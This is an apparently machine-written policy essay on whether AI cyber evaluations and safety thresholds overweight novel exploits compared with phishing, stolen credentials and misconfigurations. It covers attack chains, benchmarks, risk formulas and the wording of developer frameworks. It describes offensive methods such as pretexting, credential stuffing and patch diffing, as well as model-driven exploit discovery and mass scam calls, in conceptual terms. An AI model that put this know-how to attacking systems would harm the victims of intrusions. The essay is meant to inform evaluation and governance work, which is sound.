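# Do AI cyber evaluations give too much weight to novel exploits?

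## What is being compared: new exploits, known flaws and ordinary ways in

AI developers and some government institutes test how much new models could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Developers have committed in writing to put stronger safeguards around a model when tests show that it has reached a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold. Much of this testing concerns exploits, which are working attacks that use a flaw in software to gain access or control the attacker should not have. Critics think the tests and thresholds give too much weight to exploits, especially new ones, when so many real intruders get in with a stolen password or a convincing phone call.

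In September 2026, OpenAI placed its model GPT-6 Astra at "Critical", the highest cybersecurity level in its safety policy. The evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) is largely about how well the model finds software flaws and writes exploits for them. Actual break-ins often start in other ways. In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which pools cases from almost a hundred contributors, software flaws are the most common way in, at 31%, but phishing (deceptive messages) accounts for 16% and the abuse of login credentials for another 13%. The security firm TrustedSec had already made the critics' case in *Mythos Memory Loss and the Part Infosec Keeps Missing*, about Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. It granted that the model is very good at finding bugs but argued that ransomware crews, extortion and stolen credentials remain the bigger problem for most organisations.

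### An ordinary intrusion

In an invented but ordinary case, someone phones an accounts clerk at a 300-person company that makes machine parts, claims to be from IT support, and talks her into giving up her password. Investigators call this pretexting, which means using a made-up story to gain someone's trust. The password is enough to log in remotely because the company has not set up a second login check. A breach report would list the phone call as the initial access vector, meaning the first recorded way the attacker got in. If the clerk had used the same password on a shopping site that later leaked its customers' login details, the attacker could instead have tried the leaked username and password on the company's login page, which is called credential stuffing.

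Once inside, the attacker finds a shared folder that every employee can open. It holds an administrator's password in plain text, which the attacker uses to reach the customer database and the backups. This is misconfiguration abuse, which means using access that an owner left open by mistake. The attacker copies the database. Verizon would call the event an incident up to this point, and a breach once somebody confirms that data reached an unauthorised party. The attacker then runs ransomware, software that encrypts the company's files until it pays, and production stops for two weeks.

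Nobody in this story wrote an exploit. The whole sequence, from choosing the target to the stopped production line, is called an attack chain. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard version in which exploitation is the fourth of seven stages, after reconnaissance, weaponisation and delivery, and before installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. For finer detail, analysts use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics (what they want to achieve at a given point) and techniques (how they do it).

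The bottleneck is the stage that most limits how many attacks succeed. In the invented case it is probably the phone call, since one person can only ring so many clerks and most of them will hang up. An AI model that could hold a thousand such conversations a day would help this attacker greatly, while one that could break into a fully updated web browser would be close to useless against this victim. If the company had trained its staff, required a second login check and locked its folders, the attacker might have no way in without an exploit, and obtaining one would become the bottleneck.

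Real intrusions often combine exploits with ordinary ways in. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* summarises the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax as a chain of a web-server flaw, passwords stored in plain text and dozens of databases. The breach could count as an "exploit" case or a "password" case, depending on which link one looks at.

### Three classes instead of two

Many real attacks, and much of the testing, fall between sophisticated exploits and routine password attacks. People usually argue about only those two classes, which are too few.

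A *novel exploit*, often called a zero-day exploit, is a working attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not know of or has not yet fixed. The attacker has to find the flaw and also write the attack. A *known-flaw exploit* (n-day or one-day exploit) is a working attack on a flaw that is already public. Writing one still takes real skill, but copying one takes hardly any, so copied exploits belong with stolen passwords, deception and misconfigurations as *mundane attack paths*, the ways in that need no new exploit. Newly written exploits for known flaws form a separate class between these and novel exploits.

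A single flaw can pass through all of these. First, someone finds it and uses it in an attack before the software's maker knows about it. The maker then learns of the problem and issues a patch, a corrected version of the code. Anybody can now compare the old code with the new, work out the mistake, and write an exploit that works against everyone who has not installed the patch. Later somebody posts working attack code, and an attacker then has to do little more than run it. The flaw stays the same throughout, but each step leaves less work for the attacker, and so less for an AI model to take over.

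The middle class complicates both sides' arguments because it requires skills close to those needed for novel exploits, but its victims are the same slow-to-patch organisations that are attacked with copied code. According to Verizon, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, and the median time to a full fix was 43 days. An attacker whose model can turn a new patch into an exploit within hours has most of those 43 days to use it, without having to find a new flaw.

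### What "exploitation" means in different places

The same word covers different things in breach records and in tests. VERIS, the vocabulary in which Verizon records its cases, has a category for exploiting a vulnerability, and all three kinds of exploit go into it: novel, newly written for a known flaw, and copied. Misconfigurations have a separate entry, as the Center for Threat-Informed Defense shows in its mapping between VERIS and ATT&CK. ATT&CK draws the line elsewhere. MITRE's *Exploit Public-Facing Application*, the catalogue's entry for attacks on internet-facing systems, defines the weakness as a software bug, a temporary glitch or a misconfiguration. For a system that faces the internet, the two vocabularies sort the ways in like this:

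| Way in | What the attacker has to produce | VERIS category | Within ATT&CK's "Exploit Public-Facing Application"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel exploit | The discovery and the exploit | Exploit vulnerability | Yes |
| Newly written exploit for a known flaw | The exploit | Exploit vulnerability | Yes |
| Copied exploit for a known flaw (mundane) | Nothing new | Exploit vulnerability | Yes |
| Misconfiguration abuse (mundane) | Nothing new | Exploit misconfiguration | Yes |
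| Stolen password or deception (mundane) | At most a good story | Stolen credentials, phishing or pretexting | No |

This makes headline figures easy to misread. Computer Weekly's *Application exploitation back in vogue, says IBM cyber unit* reports IBM's finding that attacks through vulnerable public-facing applications have risen 44% and overtaken credential abuse. That may support testing for novel exploits, but a rise in copied attacks on old, unpatched software would produce the same headline. So would a rise in carelessly exposed databases, if IBM's analysts follow ATT&CK's wording.

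Benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) can also blur these classes. ExploitBench, on which Astra got a perfect score, consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a description of each flaw and the patch, but no working attack, so the test belongs to the middle of the three classes. CVE-Bench, which Yan also describes, uses 40 published flaws in web applications. In its "zero-day" setting, the testers withhold the description from the model, but the flaw is already public. A model that succeeds there has rediscovered a known flaw, which is decent evidence that it could find unknown ones.

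A test on a known flaw is also weaker evidence of a model's skill, because the model may have read about the flaw during training. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) raise this problem for public benchmarks in general in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* They responded by testing models in five nonpublic environments, partly on unpatched flaws that they had disclosed only privately. All but one of the flaws in OpenAI's internal test, Sandbox Bench, are zero-days in the strict sense. Models also sometimes use a different class of flaw from the one being tested. While working through a set of recently disclosed V8 flaws, Astra found and used two that nobody had reported.

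### Capability, uplift, risk and harm

An exploit test measures *capability*, which is what a model can do under the conditions of the test. A few more steps have to happen before that capability harms anyone.

*Uplift* is how much more an attacker can achieve with a model than without it. An uplift study measures this directly by having one group of people attempt a task with the model and another attempt it with, say, only a search engine. A highly capable model gives no uplift if older models or free tools already work just as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines *risk* as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, and uses "marginal risk" for the risk that a model's release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. *Harm* is the damage itself, such as two weeks without production or customers'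 data put up for sale.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, connect these quantities by splitting the risk from one type of attack into four factors. In simplified form:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

In an invented example, fifty groups each make 20 attempts a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $400,000. That is 1,000 attempts, 10 successes and $4 million of damage a year. If a model that writes their messages lets the groups make three times as many attempts at the same success rate, the damage rises to $12 million, and no exploit test would detect the change. Murray and colleagues call this increase in attempts volume uplift. They distinguish it from efficacy uplift, which is a better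 chance of success per attempt, and target uplift, which is the ability to go after larger and better-defended victims. Exploit-writing plausibly matters most for target uplift, because well-defended victims have closed off the easier ways in.

Developers write their policies around capability mostly because they can measure it. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, concedes that risk thresholds would be more direct, but finds them hard to apply reliably because future risks are so uncertain. Murray and colleagues accept that capability tests are reproducible and build on these tests, but call capability an imperfect proxy for risk.

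### Three versions of the charge

"Too much weight on novel exploits" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for another.

The mildest version of the criticism concerns the share of tests devoted to exploitation. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that exploitation gets much of the attention, while reconnaissance, evasion of defences and persistence (staying inside a system unnoticed) get too little. Newer work still has such gaps. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) is a cyber range, a simulated network on which a model attempts an intrusion of several steps. It goes beyond the initial exploit but leaves out phishing and other social engineering, attacks on Windows domains and the abuse of cloud permissions. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) reviews the leading benchmarks and finds that together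 they do not cover the full attack lifecycle. CVE-Bench blocks brute-force password guessing as a shortcut, which is sensible if the aim is to measure exploitation, but a real attacker would use it.

An inventory of the tests would settle this version, if it showed which steps of the attack chain they cover, in how much depth, and which of the results developers use. The inventory has to be careful, because the Frontier Model Forum lists reconnaissance, social engineering and network operations among the skills that evaluations already cover.

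A stronger version of the claim is that exploits carry too much weight in the thresholds. A developer could run a balanced set of tests and still let exploits alone decide when safeguards apply. The Frontier Model Forum reports that nearly every company treats the discovery of zero-day exploits as a major threshold marker. The relevant evidence is the wording of the policies and the reasons developers give when they declare a threshold crossed. One check is whether a model that is excellent at deception and at moving through badly configured networks, but mediocre at writing exploits, could ever trigger the safeguards. The word "novel" can also refer to more than exploits. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends capture-the-flag tests, in which a model breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to retrieve a hidden string, for judging "novel/expert attack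 creation". It defines this as creating new or sophisticated attack strategies, and a strategy can be new without using any new exploits.

The most consequential version of the question compares the weight evaluations give to exploits with the *harm that AI adds*. Breach statistics alone cannot answer it, although critics often cite them as if they could. Suppose that of 1,000 breaches a year, 500 begin with a password and 20 with a novel exploit. If AI increases the password breaches by 2% and the novel-exploit breaches tenfold, it adds 10 of the first and 180 of the second, and the testers were right to worry about exploits. If the two effects were reversed, the testers would be badly wrong. The evidence therefore has to show what AI changes. It can come from uplift studies, records of what attackers ask models to do, and reports of AI-assisted intrusions detailed enough to show which step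 the model made easier.

Murray and colleagues tried to estimate that change for nine attack scenarios, and they advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. To represent what AI can do, they used scores from two benchmarks, one of which, Cybench, is a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges in finding and exploiting flaws. Estimating added harm from exploit scores requires expert judgement about everything those scores leave out, including how well a model can persuade a clerk to reveal her password.

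## Theory: what would make the weight on exploits too large

An evaluation gives exploits too much weight if they make up a larger share of the evaluation than of the harm that AI adds. Estimating their share of that harm takes three numbers for each attack path: how many incidents a year happen that way now, by what percentage AI increases that number, and how much harm an average incident does.

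added harm = sum over all paths of (current incidents × proportional increase from AI × loss per incident)

This is a compact version of the formula Murray and colleagues use. It multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts and their chance of success to get a single count of incidents, and assumes that AI doesn't change the damage per incident.

### An invented example

Suppose that a country has 92 serious incidents a year, divided as follows. All the numbers are invented.

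| Path | Incidents a year | Share of incidents | Loss per incident | Increase from AI | Added harm | Share of added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen or guessed credentials | 60 | 65% | $1m | 10% | $6m | 13% |
| Known-flaw exploits | 30 | 33% | $1m | 30% | $9m | 20% |
| Novel exploits | 2 | 2% | $5m | 300% | $30m | 67% |

AI adds six credential incidents, nine known-flaw incidents and six novel-exploit incidents. An evaluator who set weights by past incidents would give novel exploits 2%, and one who set them by past losses would give them 10%. But novel exploits account for two-thirds of the harm AI adds.

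This result depends almost entirely on the 300% increase in novel-exploit incidents. If AI increases them by only 50%, it adds one incident and $5 million in damage, which is less than the $6 million it adds through credentials. The increase would have to be 60% to match credentials (2 × $5m × 0.6 = $6m) and 90% to match known-flaw exploits. Credential incidents already cost this country $60 million a year and novel-exploit incidents cost $10 million, so the percentage increase in novel-exploit incidents has to be six times as large to add the same damage.

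Arguments from breach statistics usually supply only the first column of figures. SecurityWeek's *No Exploits Required* (2026), written by a former head of the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws, cites Google's finding that 32% of intrusions began with an exploit and points out that the other 68% did not. This is a good reason for companies to look beyond patching, but it is not a good reason for evaluators to change their weights.

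The increase is a form of uplift, so it depends on what attackers could already use. The security technologist Bruce Schneier reports in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026) that the company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results for Mythos with smaller, cheaper models. If attackers can get most of the 300% increase from those models, a developer that withholds its newest model prevents much less than $30 million of harm. The same reasoning applies to phishing, probably more strongly, because models that write a good email have been public for years. The next model may therefore add almost no harm on a path where AI as a whole has already added a great deal.

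A real estimate would be harder to make. AI might raise the loss per incident as well as the number of incidents, for instance by picking out the most valuable files to steal, and the two increases multiply. If each credential incident became 10% more damaging as well as 10% more common, the added harm on that path would be $12.6 million instead of $6 million. A percentage increase also doesn't work for attacks that nobody carries out today, because any multiple of zero is zero. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateurs attacking the control systems of a uranium plant. An analyst would have to estimate the number of new incidents directly, with no history to go on. This makes it harder to judge exploits, since attacks that used to be impossible are a large part of what people fear from them.

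Murray and colleagues estimated the increases for their nine scenarios, and the largest at the time was for phishing by amateurs. Their estimators thought that models of late 2025 could already personalise emails and research the victims. For attacks on large infrastructure, they wrote that AI could not yet help meaningfully with sophisticated exploits, but that a model able to solve all the benchmark tasks probably could. For eight of the scenarios, the only estimators were language models playing security experts. For the other, the team also asked nine human experts, who expected much larger increases, in places more than ten times as large. The ranking may also be out of date. Less than a year later, Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, so the obstacle the estimators described has at least shrunk.

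### Attackers who change paths

In practice, the same attackers choose between paths and switch when prices change, but the simple sum treats each path as if it had its own attackers.

Böhme and Moore (2010) call their model of this the iterated weakest link. A defender faces several possible attacks, each with its own countermeasure, and does not know for certain which is cheapest to carry out. In each round the attacker uses the cheapest attack still open, if it is profitable, and the defender then decides which to close. Their real-world example is British payment cards. When banks replaced signatures with chips and PINs, fraud in shops fell. But criminals kept cloning British cards and withdrew cash at foreign machines that lacked the new protection, and fraud without a physical card rose far above the banks' forecasts. TrustedSec describes the same pattern with exploits. After browser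 makers removed Java, Flash and other exploitable plug-ins, attackers moved to Office macros and scripts, ordinary features that businesses could not easily switch off.

In the invented example, suppose the six additional novel-exploit incidents come from gangs that would otherwise each have carried out one credential attack. There are then six fewer credential attacks, and novel exploits add a net $24 million of harm instead of $30 million. A safeguard that kept the gangs from getting the exploits would also prevent only $24 million of harm, because the gangs would go back to stealing passwords.

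Defences can change the weights by more than that. *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026), a paper about future mobile networks, works out when an attacker should pay for a new way in instead of using the ordinary ones. The condition is

K < (ν² / 2c) × (yield of the new route² − yield of the ordinary routes²)

where K is the cost of discovering and carrying out the new attack, ν measures the attacker's capability or the value of the operation, and c reflects how costly effort is. The yields enter as squares because an attacker with a better route also finds it worthwhile to put in more effort. With invented numbers, let ν²/2c be $1 million, the ordinary yield 2 and the new yield 3. The new route is then worth an extra $5 million (9 − 4), and an attacker who would have to spend $6 million on it will not bother. If AI cuts the cost to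 $4 million, it becomes worth buying. But it also becomes worth buying at the old price of $6 million if defenders halve the ordinary yield from 2 to 1, since the gain is then $8 million.

The increase in novel exploits therefore depends partly on how well the victims are defended. The paper also proves that better password security drives some attackers out of business, and it gives the capable ones who remain more reason to look for novel exploits. Exploits deserve more weight in a forecast for well-defended banks than in one for small manufacturers. The condition also implies that attackers will respond suddenly. A model's exploit scores could climb for a long time without affecting attacks, until one more improvement takes many attackers past the point where switching becomes profitable.

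Some attacks need two paths at once. Google's threat analysts have described the first novel exploit they are confident someone developed with AI. *The First AI-Built Zero-Day Is Not the Interesting Part* (Unmitigated Risk, 2026) explains that it bypassed the second login check in a web-based administration tool, but only for an attacker who already had a valid username and password. Counting this attack under both credentials and novel exploits would count the harm twice, and there is no natural way to divide the harm between them because the attack fails if either is missing.

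For chains like this it makes more sense to multiply the probabilities of each step, as Murray and colleagues do within each scenario. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of getting a password and then a 2% chance of getting past the second check, so that 1% of attempts succeed. A model that made password theft always succeed would double the number of successful attacks, while one that made the bypass always succeed would multiply it by fifty. If the victim had no second check, the bypass would not increase the number at all. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind build their evaluation framework around bottlenecks like the second check.

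### The case against the present emphasis

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) objects to treating a test score as a measure of risk. A risk assessment normally identifies a hazard, estimates how often it will occur and estimates the consequences. According to the paper, a benchmark identifies a hazard and provides some of the information needed to estimate its frequency. Frequency also depends on whether attackers adopt the technique, which they are more likely to do if it cuts their costs, lets them attack many victims at once, needs little expertise or helps them evade defences. The consequences depend on who uses it, whether it allows a new kind of attack and whether it enables attacks by people who could not carry them out before.

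Their running example is phishing. Language models seem to meet every condition for adoption because they write cheaply and in bulk for people with little skill, and fluent text might get past spam filters. Yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing reports in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. The Anti-Phishing Working Group saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sharp drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web domains. This suggests that a shortage of free domains limited phishing more than a shortage of well-written emails did. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers make their messages implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, testing how convincing a model's emails are may measure the wrong skill.

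Lukošiūtė and Swanda then fully assessed one hazard, attackers who ask a chat assistant for help with small technical jobs. They wrote 100 questions based on techniques in ATT&CK, worded to hide their purpose, and put them to three models. The models complied with 90% to 99% of the requests. GPT-4's answers were correct 52% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's 33%. Lukošiūtė and Swanda still judged the risk to be only moderate. The assistants sped up known techniques for people who already had some technical knowledge, but offered no dramatic savings or increase in scale.

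In the formula, this argument concerns the proportional increase, and specifically how badly test scores predict it. It seems right, but it gives no special reason to move weight from exploits to deception, because deception is the paper's best example of a capability that failed to produce more attacks. An evaluator who replaced exploit tests with tests of persuasive emails would make the same mistake on a different path. The verdict on chat assistants is also dated, because it concerns models that answered questions one at a time. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expected considerably more risk from tools that automated the work after a break-in, if such tools became openly available.

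They also discuss the objection that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become dangerous, so evaluators should test broadly and treat the results as an early warning. They answer that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. This is fair, although a test that takes little time might be worth running as an early warning even when the present risk is low.

Joshua Saxe, in *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks* (2026), applies similar reasoning to exploits. He disputes the assumption, common in reactions to Mythos, that exponential growth in the ability to find flaws will produce exponential growth in attacks. By the same logic, he argues, free chatbots should have caused a huge increase in social engineering, as should synthetic voices in phone fraud and deepfakes in misinformation. He sees some of each, but much less than people predicted. Attackers take the easiest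 route to the result they want, and for most of them phishing, credential stuffing and known flaws are good enough. Using a novel exploit against a real target takes more skill and infrastructure than expanding a phishing business with AI, so he expects attackers to adopt novel exploits more slowly.

Saxe in effect predicts an increase closer to 50% than 300%. The weakness in the argument is that it describes only "most" attackers. Novel exploits account for two of the 92 incidents in the invented example, so nearly every attacker could fit Saxe's description and the total for novel exploits could still quadruple if the few who were short of exploits suddenly had plenty. Saxe asks which groups a model like Mythos would unblock and how much more they would accomplish. The answer would determine the size of the increase, but the essay leaves the question open.

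A reader disputed his analogy in a comment below the essay, arguing that the deluge did arrive and citing FBI internet crime data in which fraud losses rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025. These figures measure dollars lost, not the number of attacks, and they include fraud in which AI played no part. The reader also describes the growth as pretty consistent since 2020, which if anything counts against AI as the cause, since ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022. If AI was responsible for a large part of the growth, Saxe would be wrong that cheap new capabilities change little, but the added harm would come from deception, which would strengthen his conclusion that evaluations give exploits too much weight.

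*Beyond Autonomous Attacks* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, focuses more on attacks that AI has already made easier. It reports Microsoft's finding that people are 4.5 times as likely to click on AI-generated phishing emails as on traditional ones. If incidents rose in proportion to clicks, they would increase by 350%. In the invented example, credential attacks need to increase by only 50% to match the $30 million from novel exploits, so a seventh of that effect would be enough. It is unclear whether even that much would remain, because someone who clicks may not give up a password, and a stolen password may not lead to a breach. The figure also compares AI-generated emails with traditional ones, while the relevant comparison for the next model is with emails written by the last one, and that difference could be close to zero.

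### The case for the emphasis

The defence of the emphasis on exploits starts from that last point. Mundane methods are already cheap, so AI can't make them much cheaper, whereas new exploits have been scarce and expensive. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the most official defender of this view, judges in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025) that the most significant development will "highly likely" come from AI-assisted vulnerability research and exploit development. In TechRadar's *AI is having its "Ford T" moment* (2026), an executive at the security firm Presidio reverses the critics' charge, arguing that much of the industry still sees AI as a phishing generator while models like Mythos industrialise the writing of exploits.

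The NCSC offers less straightforward support than that sentence suggests. It includes flaws in configuration as well as in code. It also says AI will "almost certainly" help attackers exploit *known* flaws. For novel exploits it says "highly likely", a weaker term on its fixed probability scale, and only for skilled groups that can adapt models or build their own. Overall, it expects AI to increase intrusions by improving existing methods.

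The claim that mundane methods are already cheap is truer of some than of others. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) explains that most internet users come to no harm in a given year, although many are easy targets, because of the effort each victim requires. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts would yield. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* divides attacks into scalable ones, whose cost hardly depends on the number of victims, and targeted ones, which need work on each victim. Bulk phishing was scalable long before language models, but a tailored phone call to an accounts clerk was not, and a model that can research the clerk and hold the conversation might make it so. The argument that mundane methods are already cheap therefore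 works for bulk email and passwords bought by the thousand, but not for mundane attacks that used to take hours of work on each victim.

Chauvin reports in *Vulnerabilities and exploits* (2026) that the US government added about 240 flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, while about 4,000 flaws published that year were rated "critical". He thinks most of this gap exists because attackers lack the time to exploit the rest. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), Murphy and Stone agree that skilled labour limits the number of attacks and that vulnerable targets are plentiful. They cite an earlier finding that turning a flaw into a working exploit took about three weeks on average.

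AI has already removed much of that labour. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes about a thousand runs of the model on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines remotely. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked the model to look overnight for flaws that would let them run code on another machine, and had a complete, working exploit by morning.

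Scarcity matters only if attackers would use more exploits when they had them. Chauvin's factor of 17 is best read as an upper limit, because it assumes that every critical flaw is usable and worth using. TrustedSec points out that many technically severe flaws have little to do with real intrusions, often because the attacker must already be inside the network to reach them. The 4,000 flaws are also public, so an exploit for any of them would be a known-flaw exploit, which makes the gap rather indirect evidence for the weight on *novel* exploits.

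Chauvin expects that finding new flaws will eventually favour defenders. Today, attackers and defenders each search a small part of the world's code and rarely find the same flaws, so attackers keep most of theirs. AI makes it possible to search nearly all of an important program, and once defenders have done so, few flaws remain for anyone else to find. He guesses that Mythos and earlier tools together found 70% to 80% of the severe flaws in the code they examined. Schneier likewise sees the record number of patches in 2026 (Microsoft issued about 620 in one month) as an example of AI helping defenders more than attackers. If they are right, the long-run increase for novel exploits could be negative.

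But finding and fixing new flaws moves some of the added harm from novel exploits to known-flaw exploits, because attackers can work backwards from a patch to the flaw it fixes. Chauvin predicts a bumpy 2026 and 2027 for this reason. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. In the long run, Chauvin worries more about AI agents that work their way through a victim's network than about exploit development, because such agents make it worthwhile to attack the many small targets that attackers never had time for. He thinks these intrusions could raise the cost of cybercrime for vulnerable people tenfold or more.

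Other arguments for the emphasis concern the loss per incident. A novel exploit can work even against victims who have installed every patch. Mythos took full control of ten fully patched programs in Anthropic's tests, which no copied exploit could have done. If the best-defended organisations also have the most to lose, a reasonable guess is that an incident causes a loss of $5 million when it involves a novel exploit and $1 million otherwise. The result depends heavily on this guess, because with equal losses of $1 million, the 300% increase would add only $6 million, the same as credentials.

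There is little evidence for the difference. Murray and colleagues compared ransomware attacks on small and large companies to see whether AI would let criminals move up to bigger victims. In their models, AI led to many more successful attacks on small companies but only modestly more on large ones. The results for infrastructure were mixed. Enormous losses also don't require a novel exploit. Equifax lost the records of about 148 million Americans through a flaw that had been public for two months when the attack began. The company had a security executive and regular audits, but it had overlooked one old application.

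One flaw can also expose many victims at once. In 2017 the WannaCry malware spread by itself to hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, while its makers collected only about $250,000 in ransom. This is a problem for any argument that relies on attackers' incentives, including Saxe's. We may be able to use incentives to estimate how many attacks are worth launching, but here the damage was some 16,000 times what the attackers collected. Such events also make averages unreliable. If AI raised the chance of a $4 billion outbreak from 1% to 2% a year, it would add $40 million of expected harm, almost as much as the $45 million from all three paths in the table. Murray and colleagues warn that experts asked for an average will probably not allow properly for such rare disasters, and suggest modelling them separately.

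WannaCry supports giving heavy weight to exploits that can spread from machine to machine, but it is weaker evidence for giving heavy weight to new ones. The exploit had been a secret of the US National Security Agency until somebody leaked it, but Microsoft had released a patch two months before the outbreak. Murphy and Stone argue that calling WannaCry a zero-day attack obscures the real cause, which was how slowly people installed the patch.

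Carlini and colleagues test on novel exploits for different reasons. Mythos already scored near the maximum on their older benchmarks, and a flaw that nobody has reported cannot have been in the training data. The team concentrated on errors in how programs handle memory, partly because software can confirm these automatically and partly because its members had long experience with them. Reporting the flaws also gets them fixed. These reasons make novel exploits a good way to measure skill, but they don't depend on the number of incidents, the increase from AI or the loss per incident. A developer could therefore accept them all and still give the results little weight in deciding when its safeguards apply.

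## Policy documents: what the capability thresholds name

A capability threshold describes one or more abilities, usually joined by "or", and a model crosses it by having any one of them. A clause about exploits therefore doesn't reduce the weight given to a clause about phishing, whereas a set of tests can give exploits a larger or smaller share of the tasks. To show that thresholds favour exploits too much, critics have to find a way for AI to add a great deal of harm that no clause covers.

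A model that is mediocre at exploits could still make a thousand scam calls a day, posing as IT support to accounts clerks. Whether such a model would trigger any safeguards depends on whose policy document applies.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has none. In the EU, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which is for developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, defines "cyber offence" as a risk but lets each developer write its own thresholds. In the US, President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told officials to set a threshold through a classified process. The texts differ a good deal in what they name:

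| Text | Unknown flaws | End-to-end attacks | Scale of attacks | Help to novices | Hardness of targets | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Implied ("discovery" of flaws) | Yes | Yes | No | In one of two examples | No |
| OpenAI, Critical | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No cyber threshold | – | – | – | – | – |
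| EU *Code of Practice for GPAI*, cyber offence | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Potential impact only |
| US order (Federal Register) | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |

None of the published wording mentions stolen passwords, deception or misconfiguration. This is only weak evidence that the thresholds exclude them, since a broad phrase like "cyber operations" can cover all three.

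### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI rates a model Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The exploit condition is that the model, given suitable tools but no human help, can find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits for them. The strategy condition is that the model can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a broad goal. OpenAI relied on the exploit condition when it rated Astra Critical.

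A model can meet the strategy condition without exploiting a software flaw. Suppose someone tells a model to get a large bank's customer records. The model poses as a supplier for several months, talks the bank's helpdesk into resetting an employee's login, and reaches the records through overly broad permissions. If the plan is new and the bank counts as hardened, the model meets the condition. OpenAI seems to have had such cases in mind. Its examples of novel operations include new methods of command and control, which is how attackers send instructions to software they have planted in a victim's network.

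The words "novel" and "hardened" exclude most real crime from the condition. The IT-support call is an old trick, and a company without a second login check is not a hardened target. Suppose the phone-scam model calls 100,000 such companies, succeeds with 1% of them and costs each of those $400,000. The calls would do $400 million in damage without bringing the model any closer to Critical.

"Novel" could also describe a plan the model worked out for itself, even if criminals had thought of it before. The phrase about giving the model only a broad goal fits that reading fairly well. "Hardened" would still exclude the 100,000 companies, although the term has no exact boundary. The Frontier Model Forum finds limited agreement among developers on which security practices a target must follow to count as well protected.

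The word "novel" probably comes more from the policy's overall design than from any view about hackers. In every area it tracks, OpenAI reserves Critical for a "qualitatively new threat vector" and uses High for abilities that make existing threats worse. In biology, for example, helping novices create known threats is High, and helping experts develop a highly dangerous new one is Critical. An ability that only increases existing kinds of cybercrime therefore belongs at High.

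### Whether the High level covers mass attacks

A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI follows this clause with "including" and two examples: automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, and automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" flaws. The phone-scam model fits neither example, but it meets the general clause because it removes the limit on how many clerks one person can phone. It also fits the risk OpenAI attaches to this level, which includes "scaling the volume of existing cyberattacks".

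So the literal text covers cheap mass attacks, which is OpenAI's best answer to the charge, but its staff may not read the text that way. OpenAI's December 2025 post *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes High as the ability either to develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems or to meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. It omits the general clause about bottlenecks. The phone-scam model doesn't fit this description, because it can't write the exploits and a thousand near-identical phone calls are neither complex nor stealthy. The post does not amend the policy, but an evaluator who worked from it would have no reason to test for mass deception.

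Safeguards apply to OpenAI's recent models whichever reading is chosen. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) records that the company has treated models as High in cybersecurity since February 2026, and that it assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, at that level too. The wording may still affect what the safeguards are meant to prevent. OpenAI said Astra's misuse safeguards had to stop people from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems and from carrying out end-to-end attacks on hardened targets, which closely matches the Critical threshold. Someone who wants help with calls to small manufacturers falls outside that description, but may well be refused anyway, because OpenAI also trains the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more generally.

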